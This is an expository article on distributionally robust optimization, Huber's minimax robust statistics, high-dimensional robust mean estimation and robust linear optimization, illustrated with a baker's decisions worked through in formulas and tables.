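# Distributionally robust optimization and minimax robustness, from statistics and operations research to machine learning

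## What it means to prepare for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the outcome depends on chance and nobody knows the exact probabilities. The decision-maker chooses a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, calculates each decision's average loss under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, and picks the decision for which this loss is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the method to statistics, control theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources). Machine learning researchers adopted it later, partly in the hope of training models that still work on data unlike their training data. DRO applies the much older minimax principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is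 least bad. The traditions that use it differ mainly in which distributions they include in the set.

### Loss, data and a change in the neighbourhood

Consider a baker who decides before dawn how many loaves to bake, in trays of ten. An unsold loaf costs her €1. A customer who finds the shelf empty costs her €3 in profit and goodwill. On any morning 10, 20 or 30 people want a loaf. The *loss* is a number that scores how badly a decision does on one case, here the euros she loses on one morning:

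| Loaves baked | 10 customers | 20 customers | 30 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €0 | €30 | €60 |
| 20 | €10 | €0 | €30 |
| 30 | €20 | €10 | €0 |

A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each level of demand, and the probabilities add up to one. The *expected loss* of a decision is its average loss, weighted by probability. The baker doesn't know the true distribution, but her notebook covers the last 100 mornings. Ten customers came on 80 of them, 20 on 15 and 30 on 5. If she treats those shares as probabilities, baking 10 loaves has an expected loss of 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 60 = €7.50. Baking 20 has an expected loss of €9.50 and baking 30 of €17.50, so she bakes 10.

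Her procedure is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means choosing the option with the lowest average loss on the data at hand. Operations researchers call it sample average approximation. Standard training of a machine learning model does the same thing on a much larger scale. The decision is how to set the model's internal numbers, a case is an input together with its correct answer, and the loss measures the model's error.

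The notebook can mislead her in two ways. The first is through chance, because a hundred mornings are only a sample. The decision that performs best on a sample often performs worse on future cases, even when those cases come from exactly the distribution that produced the data. Kuhn and colleagues note that this effect is called "error maximization" in finance, "overfitting" in statistics and machine learning, "optimization bias" in stochastic programming and "the optimizer's curse" in decision analysis.

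The other is change. Suppose an office opens across the road, and from then on 10 customers come on half the mornings, 20 on a fifth and 30 on the remaining three tenths. Baking 10 loaves now loses €24 on average, more than three times the baker's estimate. A difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one encountered in use is called a *distribution shift*. Recording more mornings would correct for bad luck, but no number of mornings from before the office opened would reveal the shift.

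### Three problems side by side

Let $x$ be a decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, treated as a random variable, $z$ one of its possible values, and $\ell(x,z)$ the loss. $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under the distribution $P$. Three formulations of the baker's choice differ only in what they assume about $Z$.

**Stochastic programming**, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955:

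$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(x,Z)$$

The problem is to find the decision with the smallest expected loss when the uncertain quantity follows the distribution $P$. The decision-maker commits to a single $P$. ERM solves the same problem with the notebook's shares in place of the unknown $P$.

**Robust optimization**:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{z\in\mathcal{U}}\ \ell(x,z)$$

The goal is to find the decision that minimizes the largest loss over all values in $\mathcal{U}$, without using probabilities. $\mathcal{U}$ is the *uncertainty set*, which contains the values that the decision must withstand.

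**Distributionally robust optimization**:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(x,Z)$$

In words: find the decision whose largest expected loss, over all the distributions in the set $\mathcal{P}$, is smallest. $\mathcal{P}$ is the *ambiguity set*. (The literature usually writes "inf" and "sup" for "min" and "max", to cover cases where no exact best or worst member exists.)

To use the third formulation, the baker needs an ambiguity set. Suppose she centres it on the notebook's distribution, her *reference distribution*, and includes every distribution she can reach by moving at most 10 percentage points of probability between the three levels of demand. Those 10 points are the *radius* of the set. If she bakes 20 loaves, the worst distribution in the set moves 10 points from the 20-customer mornings, which cost her nothing, to the 30-customer mornings, which cost her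 €30. Her expected loss rises from €9.50 to €12.50. If she bakes 10, the worst distribution moves 10 points from the 10-customer mornings to the 30-customer mornings, and her expected loss rises from €7.50 to €13.50. The worst distribution depends on the decision, so she has to recompute it for each one.

| Loaves baked | Expected loss on the notebook's shares | Largest loss on any morning | Largest expected loss within 10 points |
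|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **€7.50** | €60 | €13.50 |
| 20 | €9.50 | €30 | **€12.50** |
| 30 | €17.50 | **€20** | €19.00 |

Each formulation picks a different number of loaves. Stochastic programming gives 10, robust optimization gives 30 and DRO gives 20.

DRO falls between stochastic programming and robust optimization in general, not only in this example. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in their review *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the other two problems as its limiting cases. If the ambiguity set holds only the true distribution, DRO is stochastic programming. If it holds every distribution on the possible values, DRO is robust optimization, because the worst distribution then puts all its probability on the worst value. The baker moves from the first case toward the second as she widens her radius. She should bake 10 loaves up to a radius of about 6.7 points, 20 from there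 to 45 points, and 30 beyond that.

Kuhn and colleagues motivate distributionally robust optimization by the weaknesses of the two methods it falls between, stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programs assume a distribution that people rarely know, and their answers can change a good deal when that distribution is slightly wrong. They are also hard to compute. The baker's expected loss is a sum of three terms, but with a hundred uncertain quantities it becomes an integral over a hundred dimensions. Robust optimization avoids both difficulties, but it treats every value in the uncertainty set alike, however improbable, which can make its decisions too cautious for practical use.

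### A game against an imagined opponent

The third formula can be read as a game in which the order of "min" and "max" is the order of play. The decision-maker first commits to $x$. An opponent, usually called nature, then sees $x$ and picks the distribution in the ambiguity set that makes the expected loss largest. This opponent is hypothetical. It is included because the expected loss under its choice is an upper bound on the expected loss under whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

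Recent papers still present the method in this two-layer form. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), for instance, calls the search for the worst distribution the "inner problem" and the search for the best decision the "outer problem". Most of the mathematical work goes into the inner problem, since it usually involves searching over infinitely many distributions.

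The order of moves can matter. In robust statistics, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains, nature moves first by corrupting the data, and the statistician chooses an estimate after seeing them. To see when the order matters, suppose the baker will bake either 10 or 20 loaves and the opponent can choose only between two distributions, "quiet" (the notebook's shares) and "busy" (the shares after the office opens). The entries are expected losses.

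| | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 loaves | €7.50 | €24.00 |
| 20 loaves | €9.50 | €14.00 |

If the baker moves first, she could lose up to €24 by baking 10 loaves and up to €14 by baking 20, so she bakes 20 and the opponent picks "busy". If the opponent moves first, she bakes 10 loaves against "quiet" and loses €7.50, or 20 against "busy" and loses €14, so the opponent picks "busy". Both orders lead to the same pair of choices and a loss of €14. That loss is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Such a pair of choices is called a *saddle point*.

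The distribution at a saddle point is the *least favourable distribution*, the member of the set under which the lowest achievable expected loss is highest. We can also find the robust decision by solving an ordinary expected-loss problem under this distribution. If the baker assumed "busy" and minimised her expected loss, she would still choose 20 loaves.

Some tables have no saddle point. Suppose the baker can also choose 30 loaves, which would lose her €17.50 under "quiet" and €12 under "busy". If she moves first, 20 loaves is still her best choice, with a worst-case loss of €14. If she moves second, she can answer "busy" with 30 loaves and lose only €12. Her worst-case loss is therefore €2 lower when she moves second, and no cell is stable.

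The gap appears because the choices are discrete. Suppose instead that she may bake any number of loaves and that the opponent may blend its two distributions in any proportion. At 24.5 loaves her expected loss is €13.10 under both "quiet" and "busy", so it is €13.10 under any blend. If the opponent blends one part "quiet" with four parts "busy", her expected loss is €13.10 for any number of loaves from 20 to 30, and no other number does better. The order of play therefore no longer matters, and the game has a saddle point again.

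Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Rahimian and Mehrotra restate for DRO, gives general conditions for this. It applies when both sets are convex, meaning that they contain every blend of their members, and compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. The loss must also be quasiconvex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the decision and quasiconcave (roughly dome-shaped) in the distribution, with some continuity. An expected loss is always quasiconcave in the distribution because it is linear in the probabilities, but it may not be quasiconvex in the decision. For neural networks it generally is not, so a worst distribution found after training may not be one on which ordinary training would have produced the same model.

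### What the guarantee covers

DRO yields a decision and also a number, the largest expected loss of that decision over the ambiguity set. For the baker the number is €12.50, and it comes with a guarantee. If the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set, the expected loss in use is at most the computed value:

$$P_{\text{true}}\in\mathcal{P}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{true}}}\,\ell(\hat{x},Z)\ \le\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(\hat{x},Z)$$

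where $\hat{x}$ is the chosen decision. The proof takes one line. The true expected loss is one of the numbers over which the maximum runs, so it can't exceed the maximum. The baker doesn't need to know which member of the set is the true one.

The bound applies to the average loss. On a morning with 30 customers, the baker who baked 20 loaves loses €30, well above €12.50, and the guarantee still holds. Robust optimization bounds the loss on every single morning (never more than €20 if she bakes 30 loaves), and this protection is much of the reason to bake the extra bread. A cap on the loss also doesn't mean that the decision is close to the best one. If the notebook's shares are exactly right, baking 20 loaves loses her €9.50 a morning on average, when €7.50 was possible. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the two issues. *Out-of-sample disappointment*, the usual criterion in operations research,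 measures how far the loss in use exceeds the loss on the data, while *excess risk*, the usual criterion in statistics, measures how far a decision falls short of the best available.

The guarantee covers only distributions in the ambiguity set. The office across the road moves 30 percentage points of probability, three times the baker's radius, and she then loses €14 on average on her 20 loaves. If 30 customers came every morning, she would lose €30 a day.

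The protection therefore depends on whether the true distribution is in the set, and the notebook's two problems need different treatment. Statistics can help with an unlucky sample. If the data are independent draws from the true distribution, the decision-maker can often choose the radius so that, with a probability of say 95 percent, the expected loss in use stays below the computed value. Rahimian and Mehrotra call this a finite-sample performance guarantee. The 95 percent refers to variation between samples, so among many bakers with notebooks from the same street, about one in twenty might have an expected loss above her bound. This calculation doesn't by itself protect against distribution shift, because it assumes that the true distribution is the one that produced the data. To cover a shift, someone has to judge how far conditions might move and make the set large enough to include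 the resulting distribution.

### Dates and names

The field began with a problem close to the baker's. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimation dealt with data in which a small share comes from an arbitrary source. Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973, and after two decades of neglect several groups revived it in the late 1990s. Delage and Ye used the name "distributionally robust optimization" in a 2010 paper, and according to Rahimian and Mehrotra it has been the dominant name ever since. Ben-Tal and colleagues helped introduce ambiguity sets centred on a reference distribution in 2013. From about 2018 researchers, Sinha and colleagues among the first, applied such methods to training neural networks.

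Kuhn and colleagues credit the older term "distributional robustness" to Huber's 1981 book, where it meant something narrower than the baker's precautions. In the second edition, Huber and Ronchetti's *Robust Statistics* (2009), a procedure is robust if small deviations from its assumptions barely affect it. The most important deviation in their account is a slight difference in shape between the true distribution and the assumed one, usually the normal curve.

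## Huber's case for protecting estimates against a small share of bad data

Huber worries about such slight differences because a statistical model is almost never exactly true. He still wants statisticians to use the model, so he also asks that a robust estimator do nearly as well as the best possible one when the model holds. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, writes that R. A. Fisher's classical theory dealt only with exact models and that Huber's paper was the first to fill this gap.

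Models fail partly because people make mistakes. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists misplaced decimal points, copying errors and readings from a different population. He also collected error counts from several fields, including a spot check of clinical data that found 8 to 12 percent gross errors and a study of seismogram readings that found 5 percent certain and 2 percent suspected ones. He concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values are the rule. The counts are half a century old and some are informal, but he also cites large, careful samples in astronomy and geodesy, which have somewhat more extreme errors than the normal curve predicts even without blunders.

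### A tenth of the readings at three times the spread

In 1960 John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, worked out how much harm such departures do. In his model, as Kafadar (2003) describes it in *John Tukey and Robustness*, most readings come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a fraction ε come from one with the same centre and standard deviation 3.

The average of $n$ clean readings has variance $1/n$. With ε = 0.10, the variance of a single reading is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the variance of the average rises to $1.8/n$, and it takes 180 readings to match the accuracy of 100 clean ones. Part of that loss is avoidable, because according to Hampel the mean is only about 70 percent efficient here, so the best estimator for this mixture would need about 70 readings where the mean needs 100. Discarding the lowest and highest 6 percent of the readings before averaging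 keeps the efficiency above about 95 percent for any ε up to 0.10.

Estimates of spread are more sensitive to bad data. For exactly normal data, the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation, a fact Fisher used against the astronomer Arthur Eddington in 1920. In Tukey's model, the mean absolute deviation becomes the more efficient of the two once ε reaches 0.0018, or about two wide readings in a thousand, which few analysts would notice. Tukey had printed 0.018, and Huber corrected the figure. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's view that the practical worry is "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since people notice gross non-normality.

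Po-Ling Loh's 2023 lecture slides, also titled *Robust Statistics*, give the standard objection to finding bad readings and deleting them. Recognizing an outlier requires a trustworthy estimate of the centre and spread, and several outliers can inflate the estimated spread so much that none of them looks unusual. Hampel grants that any halfway reasonable rejection rule prevents the worst errors. He thought the habit of rejecting outliers was one reason statisticians had got along with the mean for so long.

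### The 1964 game

Huber turned the problem into a game against nature. Nature may choose any distribution in the set

$$\mathcal{P}_\varepsilon=\{\,F:\ F=(1-\varepsilon)\Phi+\varepsilon H,\ \ H\ \text{symmetric}\,\}$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution and $H$ is otherwise arbitrary. This is the *contamination model*. In the terms of the previous section it is an ambiguity set with radius ε, but its reference distribution is an assumed curve, whereas the baker took hers from her notebook.

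The statistician chooses an *M-estimator*. She picks a function ρ that scores the distance between a reading and a proposed centre, and her estimate $T$ is the value that minimizes $\sum_i \rho(x_i-T)$. This is empirical risk minimization with ρ as the loss. Squared distance gives the mean and absolute distance gives the median. The derivative of ρ, written ψ, measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. For the mean, this pull grows in proportion to the reading's distance from the estimate, without limit.

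For large samples the variance of the estimate is close to $V/n$, where

$$V(\psi,F)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_F\,\psi(X)^2}{\left(\mathbb{E}_F\,\psi'(X)\right)^2}$$

The numerator measures how noisy the pulls are, and the denominator measures how quickly their total changes as the estimate moves. The statistician looks for the ψ that minimizes the largest $V$ over the set. Distributionally robust optimization has the same order of play, but its payoff is an expected loss instead of a variance.

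Huber found the saddle point. The least favourable distribution has the density

$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x) & |x|\le k\\[2pt](1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)} & |x|>k\end{cases}$$

where φ is the normal density. It follows the normal curve in the middle, and beyond $\pm k$ it falls off exponentially, which is slower. The contamination therefore lies entirely outside $\pm k$. Since the total area under $f_0$ must be one, ε fixes $k$:

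$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

This gives $k$ ≈ 1.40 at ε = 0.05 and $k$ ≈ 1.14 at ε = 0.10.

A statistician who knew that the data came from $f_0$ would use maximum likelihood, which picks the centre that makes the data most probable. Its pull function, $-f_0'/f_0$, equals $x$ up to a distance of $k$ from the centre, just as for the mean, and stays at $\pm k$ beyond that. A reading farther away than $k$ therefore pulls only as hard as one at distance $k$. The corresponding ρ is the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic up to $k$ and linear after that.

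Two checks confirm the saddle point. If the statistician uses the clipped pull, a contaminating reading can add at most $k^2$ to the numerator of $V$, and it adds nothing to the denominator if it lies beyond $k$. The distribution $f_0$ puts all its contamination beyond $k$, so nature can't raise $V$ any further. If nature plays $f_0$, the clipped pull gives the maximum likelihood estimate, and no M-estimator has a lower large-sample variance than that, so the statistician can't improve either.

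Huber wrote that he had expected the worst distribution to have much heavier tails. Heavier tails would do no more harm to the clipped estimator, because a reading at 1,000 shifts it exactly as much as a reading at 2. But if the bad readings were at 1,000, a statistician who knew this could discard them and get a better estimate. Exponential tails blend into the normal curve, so even a statistician who knew the distribution could not improve on the clipped estimator.

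The baker's scales show the arithmetic. She weighs a sack of flour five times, with errors whose standard deviation is 0.2 kg, and reads 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.0. She types the last one as 100. The mean jumps from 9.96 to 27.96 kg. Huber's estimator with $k$ = 1.14 cuts every distance off at 1.14 × 0.2 = 0.228 kg and gives 10.01 kg. (In practice the spread is unknown too, and she would need a robust estimate of it, such as one based on the median distance from the median.)

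The next table gives $V$ for three estimators. The last two columns assume 10 percent contamination.

| Estimator | Clean normal data | Tukey's mixture | Worst symmetric $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **1.00** | 1.80 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Huber, $k$ = 1.14 | 1.08 | **1.31** | **1.49** |

The protection raises the estimator's variance on clean data by 8 percent, so the estimator is nearly optimal when the model holds exactly. It is also safe when the model is slightly wrong.

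The exact form of the minimax estimator depends on the set of distributions considered. Collins and Wiens (1985), in *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models*, studied assumed densities that are not strongly unimodal, the condition on which the exponential tails rely. Huber also solved the problem for symmetric distributions whose cumulative probabilities are everywhere within ε of the normal distribution's, when ε is at most about 0.03. *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extended his solution to larger values.

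### Clipping a test

The same idea works for deciding between two hypotheses. The classical *likelihood ratio test* divides each reading's probability density under hypothesis $P_1$ by its density under $P_0$ and multiplies the ratios. A large product favours $P_1$. Suppose $P_0$ and $P_1$ are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 1 respectively. Nine readings of 0 favour $P_0$ by about 90 to 1. A tenth reading of 20, perhaps a typing error for 2.0, contributes a ratio of about 290 million, and the test now favours $P_1$ by about three million to one.

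Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, replaced each hypothesis by a neighbourhood of distributions around it. If the two neighbourhoods don't overlap, they contain a pair of distributions, one from each, that is hardest to tell apart. The likelihood ratio of this pair is the original ratio clipped from above and below. Lecture slides by Aaditya Ramdas, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, present clipping as the natural fix for a product that a single factor near zero or infinity can upset. If the baker's upper limit were 3, the reading of 20 would count as 3 and the evidence would still favour $P_0$ by 30 to 1.

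Huber and Volker Strassen generalized this in 1973. For a set of distributions, let $v(A)$ be the largest probability that any member gives to the event $A$. In the contamination model this is $(1-\varepsilon)P_0(A)+\varepsilon$ for any event that can happen at all. They proved that a least favourable pair exists whenever these upper probabilities satisfy

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B)$$

along with some continuity conditions. The function $v$ is a type of *Choquet capacity*, and the inequality is what lets one pair of distributions be the worst for every sample size and every cut-off. Many sets don't satisfy it. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that minimax tests exist at any sample size for contamination sets and for sets that limit how much probability may move (the baker's kind). For sets built on divergences, which measure how far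 one distribution reweights another, the theory guarantees them only as the sample grows without limit. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends Huber's construction to hypotheses that are whole families of distributions, and lets the analyst stop collecting data at any moment without raising the rate of false alarms.

### Lopsided errors

The 1964 variance result depends on $H$ being symmetric. If bad readings fall equally on both sides, the centre stays where it is and only the variance matters. Real errors may not be symmetric. The baker's slip turned 10.0 into 100, and no equally large error below balanced it. Contamination on one side shifts the estimate, and more data doesn't remove the shift.

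Huber treated this problem separately in the same paper. Among estimators that move along with the data when every reading shifts by the same amount, the median has the smallest worst-case bias, $\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$, which is 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 0.10. No such estimator can do better because two normal distributions with centres 0.28 standard deviations apart can produce identical data when suitably chosen bad readings make up 10 percent of each. Any estimate then misses one of the two centres by at least 0.14.

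The variance result and the bias result lead to different estimators, and Huber's critics wanted one that handles both. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, allowed asymmetric contamination but made the asymmetry shrink as the sample grows, so that bias and random error stay comparable in size. He then found the estimator with the smallest worst-case mean squared error, which combines the two, and obtained a result analogous to Huber's. The assumption is mathematically convenient, but the asymmetry caused by a faulty instrument doesn't shrink as more readings are taken.

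Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, kept the share of bad data fixed. To show how badly the symmetric theory can mislead, they first drew 10,000 samples at each of several sample sizes, placed a fixed share of the readings 4 standard deviations to one side of the centre, and computed the usual 95 percent confidence interval from Huber's estimator with the cut-off at 1.345. With 10 percent contamination, the interval contained the true centre in 91 percent of samples of 20 readings, 67 percent of samples of 100 and 39 percent of samples of 200. Coverage fell because the interval narrows around the wrong value as data accumulate. With 20 percent contamination and 200 readings, the interval practically never contained the true centre.

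Their remedy minimizes the worst-case length of an interval that allows for bias as well as variance. In every case they computed, Huber's clipped function with a smaller cut-off approximated the optimal pull function extremely well. For 95 percent intervals and ε = 0.10, the cut-off is about 0.79 for 20 readings and 0.34 for 500, so the estimator moves closer to the median as the sample grows. The objection therefore changes the cut-off but not the shape of Huber's estimator. Allowing for bias also makes the interval much wider than one that ignores it. With 500 readings it still extends 0.24 standard deviations either way, and bias accounts for more than half of that.

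### Influence and breakdown

Hampel had built a second theory of robustness in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and it does without a worst case over a whole set. It asks how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination at a single point. Let $T(F)$ be the value that the estimator settles on when the data come from $F$, and let $\Delta_x$ be the distribution with all its probability at $x$. The *influence function* is

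$$IF(x)=\lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F+t\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{t}$$

The influence function measures how much a small share of bad readings at $x$ shifts an estimate, divided by that share. For the mean of standard normal data it equals $x$, so a single distant reading can shift the mean by any amount. For the median it is 1.25 for every positive $x$ and −1.25 for every negative $x$. For Huber's estimator with $k$ = 1.14, it is proportional to $x$ between −1.14 and 1.14, and stays at −1.53 below that range and 1.53 above it.

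Hampel then looked for the estimator with the smallest variance at the exact model among those whose influence stays below a given bound. For the centre of a normal distribution, this is again Huber's estimator, with the bound determining $k$. The two approaches agree partly because, as Loh derives, the worst bias over the contamination set is roughly ε times the largest influence when ε is small. Since Hampel's method doesn't need symmetry, statisticians could apply it to problems where Huber's game is hard to solve, such as estimating a spread.

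The influence function is a derivative, so it describes only small disturbances. The *breakdown point* is the largest share of the data that can be replaced with arbitrary values while the estimate stays within fixed bounds. It is zero for the mean, one half for the median, and α for a mean that drops a share α of the readings at each end. Huber compared the influence function to a bridge's response to a very small load, and the breakdown point to the load under which the bridge collapses. By a rule of thumb that Loh reproduces from a book by Hampel and colleagues, the influence function predicts the bias quite accurately when the share of bad data is up to about a quarter of the breakdown point.

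A high breakdown point does not guarantee a good estimate. The median has the highest possible breakdown point, but on clean normal data it is only as precise as the mean of less than two-thirds of the observations. Huber thought that some statisticians had come to overrate the breakdown point, and he called uncritical insistence on a value near 50 percent as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with a value below 5 percent.

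Hampel also identified problems where robust estimation doesn't apply. If someone wants the average income of a population, the few very large incomes belong in the calculation, and clipping them would give a wrong answer. In such cases, he wrote, one can do little except look carefully at the tails and otherwise "hope and pray". Huber's method suits a statistician who regards extreme readings as errors in her data, rather than one preparing for extreme cases that will really occur later.

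### Simulated and historical data

Theory for infinitely large samples doesn't show how estimators behave on twenty readings. In the academic year 1970–71, Tukey, Huber, Hampel and three colleagues at Princeton used simulation to compare estimators of a distribution's centre. They tested 64 estimators by Kafadar's count, or "some 68" as Huber remembers, in about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. The distributions ranged from the normal to ones with extremely heavy tails. In some samples, exactly one reading came from a distribution with ten times the standard deviation of the rest.

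The mean did so badly that, by Hampel's account, the study included it only marginally, for reference. According to Huber, Tukey later said it didn't matter which robust method people used as long as they used one, because a user can hardly notice the difference between efficiencies of 90 and 100 percent. Tukey recommended running a classical and a robust analysis side by side and thinking hard whenever they disagree.

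The study had a built-in bias toward robust methods, since its designers considered only departures with tails longer than the normal. They also kept every error distribution symmetric, so the study couldn't test the objection about lopsided errors. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, applied eleven estimators to twenty sets of historical measurements and compared the results with the modern values. The measurements were of the sun's parallax (which gives its distance) from 1761, the earth's mean density from 1798, and the speed of light from around 1880. Light trimming improved on the mean somewhat, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators.

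The result is a reason to temper the enthusiasm of the time, and it has two likely explanations. First, experiments like these often have a systematic error that moves every reading in the same direction. Clipping individual readings can't correct this error, because the contamination model assumes that most of the data are centred on the truth. Second, the measurements came from skilled, careful observers, while the case for robust methods is strongest for routine data that nobody inspects. Twenty data sets on three physical constants can't show how often such data occur.

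### Many dimensions

When each case consists of $d$ numbers instead of one, estimating each coordinate separately with a robust method such as the median becomes less accurate as $d$ grows. Suppose good points come from a normal distribution centred at the origin, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and the other 10 percent of the data lies at the point (1, 1, …, 1). The median of every coordinate then moves by 0.14, the most that 10 percent of bad data can move it. The combined error is a distance of $0.14\sqrt{d}$, which is 1.4 for 100 coordinates and 14 for 10,000. Looking for distant points doesn't help, because (1, 1, …, 1) is $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, about as far as a typical good point.

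Statisticians knew that an error independent of $d$ was possible. Tukey's many-dimensional median achieves one, but the known methods for computing it exactly take time that grows exponentially with $d$. In 2016 two groups of computer scientists found efficient alternatives. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, by Lai, Rao and Vempala, reduced the dependence on $d$ to a logarithmic factor. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and colleagues, removed that factor, with an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for normal data with known covariance.

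Their method relies on the fact that bad points can't move the mean far in any direction without increasing the variance there. In the example, the good points have variance 1 in every direction. Along the diagonal through (1, 1, …, 1), the contaminated data have variance 0.9 + 0.09$d$, which is about 901 when $d$ = 10,000. More generally, if a share ε of bad points moves the mean by δ in some direction, it adds roughly $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance there. The algorithm looks for the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is close to 1, the bad points can't have moved the mean much, and the algorithm returns the ordinary mean of the data. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out in that direction, using a rule that discards more bad points than good ones on average, and repeats the search.

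This step uses knowledge of how good data vary. If the covariance is unknown, a large variance could come from the good data, and the 2016 paper needed a more elaborate method that also relies on the good data being normally distributed. In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence that fast algorithms can't remove the factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ when an adversary may alter the data in any way. They showed this for a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that work only with averages over the data. In 2019, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge brought the running time close to the time needed to read the data.

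Under Huber's contamination, as in one dimension, the error never falls below a multiple of ε, however many readings there are, because the bad points can make two different centres look identical. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis, Kane and Pittas, 2025) assumes instead that each bad point can be centred anywhere but has the same normal noise as the good points. Bad points then can't be placed precisely enough to make two different centres look identical, and the paper's algorithm estimates the true centre to any desired accuracy, given enough data.

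## Robust optimization and decisions that hold for every value in a set

Huber's estimators limit the harm that a few very bad readings can do. Engineers and planners often have a different problem, in which all their numbers are slightly wrong and a plan that is optimal on paper violates a constraint. Robust optimization addresses this by dropping probabilities and requiring a decision that works for every value in an uncertainty set. In *Robust Optimization* (2009), Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski describe Huber's statistics and support vector machines, a type of classifier, as related to the field, but add that nobody had yet worked out the precise connection to Huber.

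### Hard constraints

A *constraint* is a condition that a decision must satisfy. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a chemical plant that splits raw materials into components and recombines them into products. No stage can use more of a component than the previous stage produced, and the composition of the raw materials varies. Stochastic programmers usually let a constraint fail with some small probability, or penalize violations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call such constraints *soft*. Their own constraints are *hard*, meaning that the planner must choose a decision before she knows the data, and it must satisfy the constraints for every value of the data in the uncertainty set. It need not satisfy them for values outside the set.

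Ben-Tal and colleagues' 2009 book gives three reasons for not relying on probabilities. First, the data of a particular plant are fixed numbers that nobody knows exactly, so it may make no sense to speak of their distribution. Second, even when the data are random, estimating the joint distribution of many quantities takes an unrealistic number of observations. Third, a probability may mean little to someone who takes a risk only once, as with a pension, because she can't rely on the law of large numbers as a weekly lottery player can. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that probabilities work well for call centres and signal processing, where similar cases recur thousands of times, and they regard the robust and probabilistic approaches as complementary.

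A Bayesian would reject the first reason, because she uses probabilities to express her own uncertainty about fixed quantities. The second reason still applies to her, since she would have to choose a distribution over hundreds of coefficients with little information to base it on.

### Turning infinitely many constraints into a few

Suppose the baker plans to bake 100 rolls, 60 rye loaves and 75 white loaves. Her recipes call for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 kg of flour per item, so she needs 20 + 30 + 60 = 110 kg. But the actual amount each recipe takes can differ from the stated amount by up to 10 percent, or 2, 3 and 6 kg for the three products. She wants to know how much flour to stock.

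Let $x_j$ be the number of units of product $j$, $a_j$ the flour that each unit takes, and $b$ the stock. The constraint has to hold for every $a$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which is the same as requiring it to hold for the worst one:

$$\sum_j a_jx_j\le b\ \ \text{for every } a\in\mathcal U\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \max_{a\in\mathcal U}\ \sum_j a_jx_j\le b$$

Replacing every constraint in this way gives the *robust counterpart* of the original problem. The right-hand form turns the infinitely many constraints on the left into one, but that constraint contains a maximization, which ordinary software can't handle directly. The remaining step is to solve the maximization by hand, and the result depends on the shape of the set.

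The simplest set lets each coefficient vary separately in an interval from $\bar a_j-\delta_j$ to $\bar a_j+\delta_j$. The worst case puts every coefficient at its unfavourable end, so the counterpart is

$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\sum_j\delta_j|x_j|\le b$$

The baker needs 110 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 121 kg. Soyster's 1973 paper gave this result for decisions that can't be negative, where it amounts to replacing each coefficient with its largest value. If $x_j$ can be negative, replacing $|x_j|$ with a new variable $y_j$ that satisfies $-y_j\le x_j\le y_j$ keeps the problem linear.

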